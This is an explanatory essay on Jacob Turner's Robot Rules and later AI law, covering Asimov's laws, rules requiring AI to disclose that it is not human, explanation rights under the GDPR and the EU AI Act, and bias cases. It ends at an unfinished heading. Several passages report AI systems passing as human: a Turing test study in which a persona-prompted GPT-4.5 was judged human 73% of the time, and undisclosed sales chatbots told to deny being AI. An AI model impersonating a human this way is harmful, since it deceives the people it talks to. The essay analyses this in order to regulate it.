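# Jacob Turner's rules for AI systems: identification, explanation, bias and kill switches

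## Jacob Turner's book and his case against Asimov's laws

Jacob Turner's *Robot Rules* (2019) is about how the law should deal with artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns people and institutions: who should pay when an AI system causes harm, whether such a system could own property or go to court, and who should regulate its makers. The eighth chapter, "Controlling the Creations", covers the rules that the systems themselves should follow. When Palgrave Macmillan published the book in November 2018, hardly any country had a law written for AI. The European Union now has a long one, so readers can compare several of Turner's proposals with rules that companies have to obey.

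Turner is a barrister at Fountain Court Chambers in London who advises companies and governments on AI law. According to Fountain Court Chambers' profile, *Jacob Turner*, he was judicial assistant to Lord Mance at the UK Supreme Court in 2015–16, and he later appeared in that court for Stephen Thaler, who wanted to patent an invention that an AI system had devised. The book began in 2016, when Mance had to address a conference on the future of law and the two men chose AI regulation as the topic. Turner helped prepare a ten-minute speech, which grew over two years into a book of nearly 400 pages.

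### Asimov's laws and the order to steal

Turner starts from the rules that most people already know. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three Laws of Robotics in his story "Runaround" in 1942. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, except an order that would break the First Law.
3. It must preserve itself, so long as this breaks neither of the other two.

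Asimov later placed another law ahead of these, the "Zeroth Law", under which a robot must not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Turner prints it as a fourth law, and his note traces it to the 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". That story only implies the idea, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry, *Laws of Robotics*, through huge, immobile machines that do slight harm to individuals for the greater good. Asimov did not write the law out until the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*. Because the Zeroth Law overrides the others, a robot that follows it may injure a person whenever it judges that humanity would otherwise suffer.

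Asimov told the BBC in 1965 that his laws were "sufficiently ambiguous" to give him story after story in which robots misbehave. Turner accepts this account and argues that the laws were written to create plots and were never a blueprint for living with real machines. A rule from a magazine story might still be a good rule, so Turner also names two gaps. The laws do not settle what a robot should do when different people give it contradictory orders, and they do not stop a robot from carrying out a wicked order that injures nobody, such as an order to steal.

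Suppose a man tells his household robot to take the bicycle from his neighbour's open shed and put it in his own garage. The First Law forbids injuring humans, but the errand injures nobody, so the Second Law obliges the robot to obey. The errand doesn't threaten the robot or humanity either, so the robot complies with all of Asimov's laws by taking the bicycle. If the neighbour then orders the robot to put the bicycle back, the Second Law gives her order the same force as his, because she is also human. The laws don't favour the robot's owner, the bicycle's owner or whoever spoke first.

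If "harm" included the loss of a bicycle, the First Law would forbid the theft, but it would also forbid the robot to outbid a rival at an auction or deliver a parking fine. Because the law also bans inaction, the robot would have to spend all its time preventing other people's losses. Asimov foresaw the problem with broad definitions of harm. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats his stories as design tests for real machines, and describes a mind-reading robot that counts hurt feelings as harm and so gives people the answers they want instead of the correct ones.

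Clarke's survey shows that neither of the gaps Turner points out was new. Asimov's own characters ask whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot or a criminal, and they try to repair the Second Law. In one story, the robots decide to obey only humans whose mind, character and knowledge make them fit to give the order. One robot then reasons that bodily form is irrelevant to who counts as human, and concludes that the fittest human it knows is another robot. This rather strengthens Turner's position, because Asimov knew the laws best and spent more than forty years finding new ways for them to fail, and his fixes failed too. In the bicycle case, the robot doesn't know who owns what or who may give orders to whom. Legal systems already answer such questions for people in long, detailed rules, which three sentences cannot replace.

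### What Turner means by AI

A law for AI has to define AI, and Turner criticizes writers who skip this step. Following the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, he argues that people cannot choose to comply with a rule they do not understand. His example of a bad definition comes from a 2011 Nevada law on self-driving cars, which defined AI as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Turner points out that this would cover headlights that turn on automatically at dusk, which need only a light sensor and a simple circuit. Nevada repealed the definition two years later.

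Turner's own definition of AI is based on choice. In a lecture at Queen's Law, a Canadian law school, in January 2019, he distinguished automation from autonomy. An automated system follows steps that people fixed in advance (if yes, go here; if no, go there), so one can trace every result back to a programmer's decision. An autonomous system has a goal and works out how to reach it, without following a script or simply choosing at random. Turner calls only autonomous systems AI. His definition excludes "expert systems", an older type of software that applies written rules, but includes a hybrid system if the part that evaluates options determines the outcome.

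The test is easy to meet in other respects. A system needs neither consciousness nor any resemblance to a human mind. Turner writes in his notes that even a modest driver-assistance feature may qualify, including one that only advises the driver, provided that it makes "choices based on evaluative principles". Because the legal problems start with systems that do one thing well, he doesn't need to predict when, or whether, machines will match people in all areas.

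Turner's favourite illustration is the 2016 Go match between AlphaGo, a program by the British company DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled the experts and even its own programmers, and many took it for a mistake. Hours later it proved to be the winning move. Turner was struck that nobody had told the program to play that move and that, as he tells it, no human player had ever thought of it. The victory itself did not impress him, because computers had been beating people at games for years.

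In *Why we need robot rules*, a short article for lawyers, Turner concludes from this that AI differs from every other technology because it can act independently and unpredictably. The law usually assigns blame by tracing a chain of causes back to somebody's choice, and an independent act in the middle can break the chain. Turner suggested in the lecture that a sufficiently independent AI system might count as such an act, which could leave the victim with nobody to sue. Britain had just dealt with part of the problem in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer may then try to recover the money from others, but the Act leaves open who they are.

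Move 37 supports Turner's argument less than he suggests. AlphaGo chose how to pursue a goal that DeepMind had set, and it could do nothing in the world except place stones on a board. Systems that are not AI in his sense can also surprise their makers. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s, could not have predicted all its moves either, and Deep Blue looks much more like automation. Turner's remark about tracing results provides a better argument. When a hand-written program goes wrong, an engineer can hope to find the instruction responsible, but a system that has learned from examples usually has no such instruction, so a legal rule that depends on finding one will fail.

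### Institutions before rules

Turner thinks that before writing rules for AI, governments should design bodies that the public trusts and that understand the technology well enough to write workable rules and enforce them. He faults both the technology companies and those governments that went straight to publishing principles, and he finds the corporate codes too general to settle anything. He doesn't think judges can do this job instead, because they take disputes as they happen to arrive and may produce haphazard, contradictory law.

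Turner's evidence in the Queen's Law lecture was genetically modified food. He said that European campaigners dominated the debate early and turned the public against the crops without scientific evidence of danger, while American regulators educated and consulted people from the start, and Americans came to accept the technology. The contrast is perhaps too simple, because acceptance measures how comfortable people feel, and they can feel comfortable under bad rules. But it does support the narrower point that a sound rule may be useless if nobody trusts the body behind it.

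Turner wants the rules to be international, and his model is the Outer Space Treaty. In the 1960s, at the height of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a few broad propositions, including that nobody would put nuclear weapons in space and that no country could colonise the Moon. Later cooperation, including the International Space Station, built on that framework. The reviewer for the Law Gazette, an English legal magazine, began the book hostile to new AI regulation and finished it largely persuaded, but disagreed with this example. The reviewer argued that both superpowers had their own reasons to present space exploration as peaceful science, and that both carried out covert research in breach of the treaty's principles.

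That objection is good, and one could take it further. States give up little when they renounce things they cannot yet do, but AI was already on the market when Turner wrote, and he himself told the Queen's audience that China saw writing AI rules as a source of influence abroad. Turner's fallback is that international law comes in degrees, from binding treaties down to recommendations and model laws that each country may copy or ignore. The reviewer thought more highly of a smaller idea in the book, an international academy to develop and spread expertise in AI law.

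If a legitimate public body ought to write the law, a barrister can only offer it drafts, so Turner's abstract calls the rules in chapter 8 "potential basic laws". He proposes five kinds. A law of identification would require an AI system to make clear that it is AI. A law of explanation would require at least some of its reasoning to be disclosed. Laws against bias would address what Turner defines, roughly, as letting a decision depend on something irrelevant to the task. Laws of limitation would keep AI out of certain uses. A kill switch would allow a system to be safely interrupted, temporarily or for good. Each proposal raises a moral question about which norm to choose and a technical one about how to build it into a machine. Unlike Asimov's First Law, none of them tries to make a robot good in every situation it might meet.

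### The European rules now in force

No world body preceded the binding rules most directly relevant to Turner's proposals, which come from two EU laws on different subjects.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and governs the use of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. It binds organisations in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. A Canadian website that tracks the clicks of visitors in Germany can therefore fall under it. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or four per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, if the effects are legal or similarly serious. It applies regardless of Turner's distinction between automation and autonomy, so it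 covers a loan refusal by a fixed formula as well as one by a neural network. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, after disagreement over its content had delayed a vote, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

The EU AI Act of 2024 specifically regulates AI. According to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Act applies to providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name; deployers, who use them in their work; and importers and distributors. Like the GDPR, it also applies to companies outside the EU that sell into the EU.

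The Act classifies systems mainly by their use and the consequences of their decisions, whereas Turner focuses on how a machine reaches its decisions. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and permits high-risk systems under strict requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives examples of high-risk systems that include AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Some other systems, including chatbots and image generators, must meet transparency requirements, and most of the rest face few requirements or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

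These duties apply in stages, and in 2026 the EU moved several of the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and, for older generative systems, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
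|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, with the Act's definitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including the duties of openness |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
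| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

In December 2026, the Act's bans, rules for general-purpose models and transparency duties are in force, but its duties for high-risk systems, the heaviest it places on any lawful use, do not yet apply. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has another year before it must comply with them. Until then, applicants rejected by the AI have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

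## The rule that AI must say it is not human

Dent-Spargo (2019) reviewed Turner's book for a robotics law magazine in *Robot Rules Review*. He found much of the material on rules for machines familiar but called the discussion of Turner's first proposal, the law of identification, "highly illuminating". Turner's notes trace the idea to two computer scientists, Toby Walsh and Oren Etzioni, and a law professor, Tim Wu.

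In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) named his proposal after Alan Turing, who devised a test of whether a computer can pass as a person, and Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Walsh admits that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. He wants to keep only its principle, that people deserve a warning until they have adjusted to a new machine. Britain dropped the flag in 1896, and Walsh accepts that society may one day repeal his law too.

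Walsh's law requires designers to build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and it requires the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction, including one with another machine. A system can meet one duty and fail the other. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that telephones businesses to make appointments and puts "um" and "uh" into its sentences. If Duplex opened every call by announcing that it was a machine, it would meet the second duty but could still fail the first, because its hesitations make it sound human. A squat delivery robot that never speaks meets the first duty, because people are unlikely to mistake it for a human, but fails the second because it doesn't identify itself.

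Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked only that AI systems identify themselves. The second of three rules in Etzioni's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is that an AI system "must clearly disclose that it is not human", and *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Etzioni, 2018) applies the rule to Twitter chatbots and poker programs. Wu wanted to ban programs that pose as people and to make automated processes declare themselves, which Turner describes as similar to Walsh's version. More recently, Dariusz Jemielniak, in a proposal published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), suggested adding a fourth law to Asimov's Laws of Robotics that would forbid deceiving humans by impersonating one.

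The design duty restricts companies far more than a duty to announce, because it could rule out a realistic voice or face altogether, while an announcement takes only one sentence. Legislators have mostly required the announcement.

### Who needs to know, and why

Turner's notes link the law to several situations, and the benefit of knowing is different in each. On the road, it helps people predict what a vehicle will do. Walsh argues that a driver who knows the approaching car is autonomous can assume that it will stop at a red light, or that its radar works in fog. He suggests special number plates or a flashing magenta light. Turner notes, as a caution, that in 2018 a self-driving vehicle travelling at 40 miles per hour killed a woman who had walked in front of it in Arizona. A label is only useful if people draw the right conclusion from it, and a pedestrian who took a magenta light to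 mean that the car would stop might have been safer without one.

In online poker, the rule is meant to keep games fair. A program never tires and calculates odds accurately. Turner cites one from Carnegie Mellon University that beat leading professionals in January 2017. Walsh notes that most poker sites already ban such programs. A player who learned that an opponent was a machine could leave the table before losing money.

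Malicious bots are a harder case. Wu's *Please Prove You're Not a Robot* (2017) criticizes programs that buy up Broadway tickets for resale, and an American consultation on internet regulation in which somebody used bots and stolen identities to submit comments in the names of hundreds of thousands of people. Labels would have made those comments worthless, since they were meant to look like public opinion, so nobody who runs such a scheme will add one voluntarily. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), a state law signed in September makes clear that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people.

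For shoppers, Turner's notes cite existing consumer law, in particular the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Under that directive, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out information the average consumer needs and the consumer therefore makes a purchase they would not otherwise have made. Whether a shop may hide that its chatbot is not human therefore depends partly on whether customers would behave differently if they knew.

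Turner's definition of AI is too narrow for this rule. It excludes a chatbot that follows a fixed script, so the chatbot would not have to say it is not human, even though the person talking to it is deceived just as much. Bots that buy tickets or post mass comments may also be too simple to be covered. California's 2019 definition works better for this rule because it covers any online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person".

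### Catching a system that stays silent

Checking compliance is fairly easy when a known company runs the chatbot. An inspector can pose as a customer, see whether the notice appears, and then ask the company for its software and records. Checking an anonymous account on a social network is harder, because the inspector has to work out whether a machine is running it.

One of Turner's notes refers to Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which a bounty hunter exposes androids by asking questions that test their empathy. Real interrogators did worse in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The table gives the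 results over 1,023 games.

| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play the same character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With those instructions, it convinced interrogators that it was human more often than the real people did. Random guessing would have produced a rate of 50%.

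Even the instructions without a character told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, so 36% is not an estimate for an ordinary customer-service bot. However, the interrogators knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, whereas a shopper asking about delivery is not on guard and has no human in a second window for comparison.

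The experiment makes it hard to defend any scheme that relies on people spotting bots by talking to them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few thought of doing so, and asking about the weather or human experiences hardly helped. The result is more favourable to Walsh's design duty. Instructions to play a character raised the rate at which the same model was judged human from 36% to 73%. A regulator can demand to see those instructions, which are much firmer evidence than an inspector's impression of a conversation.

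Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* proposes a narrower rule, that an autonomous AI must identify itself whenever anyone asks. This spares people constant notices and lets an inspector check compliance by asking. But in Jones and Bergen's study, players directly asked whether the other party was human in only 19% of games, even though they had good reason to ask. An operator who intends to deceive will also instruct the system to deny being an AI.

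Enforcement can hurt people as well. When California was debating its first law, BuzzFeed News pointed out that if a Californian reported an unlabelled account as a bot, the person behind it might have to reveal their identity to disprove the charge. A dissident or whistleblower could lose their anonymity because of a stranger's suspicion. The risk is much smaller if the law applies only to businesses dealing with customers, and most of the newer laws are limited in roughly this way.

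### Five laws compared

California's first bot law, *Senate Bill No. 1001* (California Legislature, 2018), has applied since July 2019. Its second, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship over many conversations. Utah passed its law in 2024 and narrowed it the next year. *(A)Identify Yourself* (Brown and Mitzenmacher, 2025) describes five state bills from 2025 that treat hiding a chatbot as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, one of which became Maine's law. Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies across the Union.

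| Law | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots | Anyone who uses a bot online with people in California | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity, so as to deceive about the content of the message and win a sale or a vote | Bots that disclose what they are; platforms that merely host them | None in the text |
| California, companion chatbots | Operators of companion platforms | A reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; always, if the operator knows that the user is a minor | Customer-service bots, limited video-game characters, simple voice assistants | Lawsuits by injured users, for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
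| Utah | Businesses using generative AI with consumers; licensed professionals | A clear question from the consumer; for professionals, a high-risk interaction | Protection for systems that disclose from the start and throughout | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Businesses dealing with consumers | A reasonable consumer could take the system for a human | No breach if the notice is clear and conspicuous | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
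| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers | The system is meant to interact directly with people | Cases where the AI is obvious; some law-enforcement systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The 2019 law is the weakest of these. A prosecutor has to prove what the bot's user intended, and deceived customers cannot sue under it directly. According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, regulators and plaintiffs may instead try California's general law on unfair competition. A bill to amend the 2019 law stalled in committee in August 2025.

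Maine's law and the companion chatbot law apply if a reasonable person would be fooled, regardless of intent. That is easier to prove, and it brings in a little of Walsh's design duty, because a company can avoid having to give notice by making its chatbot obviously a machine. An Alabama bill in Brown and Mitzenmacher's survey came even closer to Walsh's duty, because a notice would not have protected the company if the consumer could still reasonably believe that a human was there.

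California changed its rules again on 10 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws amending the companion chatbot law. The larger one, Adam's Law, requires operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The existing law makes operators remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, which suggests that legislators doubted minors would keep a single opening notice in mind. The companion law doesn't cover customer service, but from 1 January 2027 a separate rule will require businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI chatbot and give them a clear way to reach a human, according to *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (Focal News, 2026).

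### A sales chatbot called Emma

Suppose a small company sells broadband contracts through a chat window on its website. The chatbot calls itself Emma, appears beside a photograph of a woman, and never says it is an AI. A customer in San Diego asks which package would suit a family of four, gets an accurate answer and buys that package.

Under California's 2019 law, Emma's name and photograph are good evidence that the company meant to mislead the customer about Emma's identity, and it clearly wanted a sale. But the law also requires that the company's purpose was to deceive her about the content of the communication. Everything Emma told her about broadband was true, so the company would have a reasonable defence. It would lose most of that defence if Emma had also said that she used the same package at home with her own children, because that would be a false statement made to win the sale.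 Without the name and photograph, a prosecutor would struggle to show any intent to mislead.

If the customer were in Lyon, Article 50 of the EU AI Act would apply regardless of what the company intended, whether Emma's answers were accurate or whether anyone bought anything. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the first interaction. Emma's provider could argue only that this was obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Jones and Bergen's results make that difficult to argue for any fluent chatbot with a human name and face.

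Article 50 also has a gap, because this duty falls on the provider. If the broadband company had Emma built and runs it under its own name, the company is the provider. If it bought a finished product and switched off the built-in notice, the provider may have met this duty, and the customer would probably have to rely on the older law against misleading omissions.

### What disclosure costs

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose that a caller is a chatbot. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment in which either a chatbot or a human made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Disclosing its identity before the conversation reduced purchases by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the disclosed chatbot less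 knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script was just as good.

A business could fairly complain that such a rule penalises it for its customers' prejudice against a competent system. But the same number also weakens the business's case under consumer law. If most of the buyers would have declined had they known, the omission changed their decisions, which is a large part of what the 2005 directive treats as misleading. The buyers may have been wrong to care, but they are entitled to refuse a loan even for a poor reason.

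The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to a chatbot in 2026. It comes from one company's telephone sales, and the drop was smaller among customers who already had experience with AI, a group that is much larger now. The drop was also smaller when the disclosure came late in the call, but Article 50 rules out late disclosure. In later experiments, Mozafari and colleagues (2022) found that disclosure reduced trust, and therefore customers' willingness to stay, when the service mattered a lot to them. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more likely to stay, perhaps because they expect less of a machine.

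The objection is stronger when disclosure would disadvantage the listener rather than the seller. Walsh concedes that robots that pass for human might make better companions for elderly people, and that an AI posing as a person could improve interactive fiction. The rule can easily accommodate fiction, because readers who agree to the pretence at the start can still enjoy it afterwards. But a person with dementia may forget the disclosure within minutes, and repeating it could cause distress each time. Walsh counts such patients among the people most easily deceived, so those who might benefit most from an exception also most need the rule's protection.

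## The rules on explaining decisions and preventing bias

Turner's law of explanation would tell people at least part of the reason a machine made a decision about them. Suppose a nurse applies online for a car loan, and the bank's neural network, a program that has learned from past loans instead of following written rules, rejects her application. An explanation could help her correct a mistake in her records or find out what would get her the loan. If she suspects discrimination, she needs an explanation to decide whether to complain.

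### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when an organisation collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what data it holds. If the organisation makes automated decisions with serious effects, each article entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't define this phrase. Turner compared the German, French and Dutch versions in a note and found its effect unclear in all three.

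Scholars disagreed about whether the phrase gave someone like the nurse a right to an explanation of her own refusal. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *International Data Privacy Law* in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding. Articles 13 and 14 also require the bank to provide its information around the time it obtains the data, when there may be no decision to explain yet. On this view, the nurse could learn that the system considers income and debt, but not why it refused her.

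Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought this too narrow. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), they argued that information is meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest an automated decision. The nurse can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. Article 15 supports their view, because she can make her request after the bank has refused her.

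Turner himself objected to the word "logic". In his Queen's Law lecture he said that legislators had taken the provision almost word for word from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, and that it sounded as if they had rule-based programs in mind. A bank with such a program could show the nurse the rule that stopped her, such as a ban on lending to anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. A neural network combines her details using a great many numbers, called weights, and no single weight is a reason. Turner preferred a draft Canadian directive that avoided the word "logic" and required a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. He thought a counterfactual analysis might satisfy it. The draft covered only federal departments, so it would not have helped a bank's customers.

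### What a counterfactual would tell the nurse

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell set out a method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program alters the nurse's details and reruns the network, searching for the smallest change that produces an approval. To compare a change in income with a change in years of employment, it divides each by how much that detail typically varies between people. The bank can then tell her that she would have got the loan if she had owed €2,000 on her credit card instead of €5,000. She can check whether the €5,000 is right and, if it is, pay some of it off.

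However, several counterfactuals are usually true, and the bank chooses which one to send. A different postcode might also have got the applicant the loan, but a bank with something to hide would prefer to cite her credit card debt. The explanation also doesn't show whether card debt should carry so much weight.

In a 2018 *Wired* article that Turner cites, David Weinberger objected that demands for explanation could force people to use simpler and less accurate systems. A bank with a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid. But the objection applies mainly to laws that require humans to be able to follow a model's inner workings. A counterfactual search only needs to run the model, so the bank can keep its most accurate one. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and statistical credit scoring has flourished there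 anyway.

### A €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument over the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

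The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from this duty. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

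The ruling also answers much of Turner's criticism. The judges compared the language versions, as he had, but treated the different wordings as complementary. They noted that the Czech and Polish texts use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". They concluded that "logic" could cover many ways of using data to reach a result, which means a bank cannot avoid the duty by choosing a neural network.

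The requirement to describe what the firm "actually applied" may become more important as AI systems write more of the explanations. In *Rationalization* (2017), which Turner's notes cite, Upol Ehsan and colleagues trained software to explain a game-playing program's moves as a human player might have explained them. Such an explanation can sound convincing but be unrelated to the real cause. If the bank's chatbot gave the nurse a plausible explanation about her debts when the real reason was her postcode, the bank would not have met the court's standard.

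Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more, and Austrian law generally denied access to data when this would expose a trade secret. The court rejected that general exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible compromise, but the process is so slow that few people would see it through over a phone contract. The customer had already won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, more than five years before the EU ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

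### Article 86 and the Healthily statement

The GDPR right applies only if a machine made the decision without meaningful human involvement. If a bank employee considers the network's score and refuses the loan herself, the nurse may lose that right. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers this case too. As quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, here the bank, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

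AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asks in an opinion piece what this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The case of the bank employee is probably the best answer. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, calls for explanations that let people recognise a violation of their rights, including the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. The amendments set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change Article 86 but postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether the nurse could use the right before December 2027.

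Companies can also explain their systems before anyone complains. In 2021 Healthily, whose app suggests possible causes of medical symptoms, published an "AI Explainability Statement" on which Turner had advised. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, which also advised, reports in *Simmons advises on world's first AI Explainability Statement* that it was the first such document the UK's data protection regulator had reviewed. Turner's profile at Fountain Court Chambers uses the word "approved", but the regulator said only that it had given feedback and welcomed the statement's publication.

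Best Practice AI's *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* describes the statement as a list of questions with non-technical answers about why the company uses AI and how it developed, tested and updated the system. Every user reads the same answers, which makes the statement useful to regulators and cautious customers. But a bank that published one would still have to explain to the nurse why it refused her.

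### When is a factor relevant?

Suppose the bank now tells the nurse that it refused her because she had worked part-time for four years. She may accept that this is the true reason and still think it unfair. Turner's test for bias is whether a characteristic is relevant to the task, so he doesn't ban any characteristic outright. For example, he says a program that maps genetic diseases commonly found in one race may take race into account, because race is relevant to that research.

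The word "relevant" is ambiguous, because it can mean that a factor helps to predict something or that it is legitimate to consider. Young men have more serious car accidents than young women, so sex helps an insurer predict claims. The EU's highest court nevertheless ruled in 2011 that insurers must stop charging men and women different premiums. Turner's test can reach the same result only if somebody first makes a moral decision that an insurer's task excludes predictions based on sex. Calling sex "irrelevant" somewhat obscures that decision.

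A system can also treat groups differently even if nobody designed it to. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, all three companies had improved, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. These figures are weak evidence about products in 2026, but they suggest that companies can fix such faults quickly once an outsider publishes the results.

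### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

Outsiders cannot always run such tests. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy and that the program should not have considered his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other grounds for it. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate, which is relevance in the predictive sense. But it required that judges receive a written warning about the program's weaknesses.

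In 2017, a federal court in Texas was more sympathetic to a challenge by Houston's teachers. Their school district used a private company's secret formula to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The teachers claimed that they had no meaningful way to check the scores, and that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away property without due process. The court allowed the claim to go to trial, but the district settled first. Turner points out that the court reached the opposite conclusion to *Loomis* but mentioned that case only in a footnote.

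The two American rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Loomis lost a final appeal while the teachers won only the chance of a trial. Turner told his Queen's audience that *Loomis* might have ended differently in Canada or in Europe, particularly given the GDPR. But the GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, so a European defendant would probably have to rely on the right to a fair trial. For private lending, the EU court's solution seems better than either American one, because the nurse's bank could keep its model confidential and a judge could still examine it.

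Full disclosure might not have settled whether COMPAS was biased. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, found that among Florida defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings could be correct. Researchers later proved that if recorded reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect score generally cannot have both the same meaning and the same rate of false alarms for each group. Lawmakers trying to prevent bias in lending must also choose between these two kinds of equality if repayment rates differ, and Turner's relevance test doesn't help them choose.

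### Testing for bias before release

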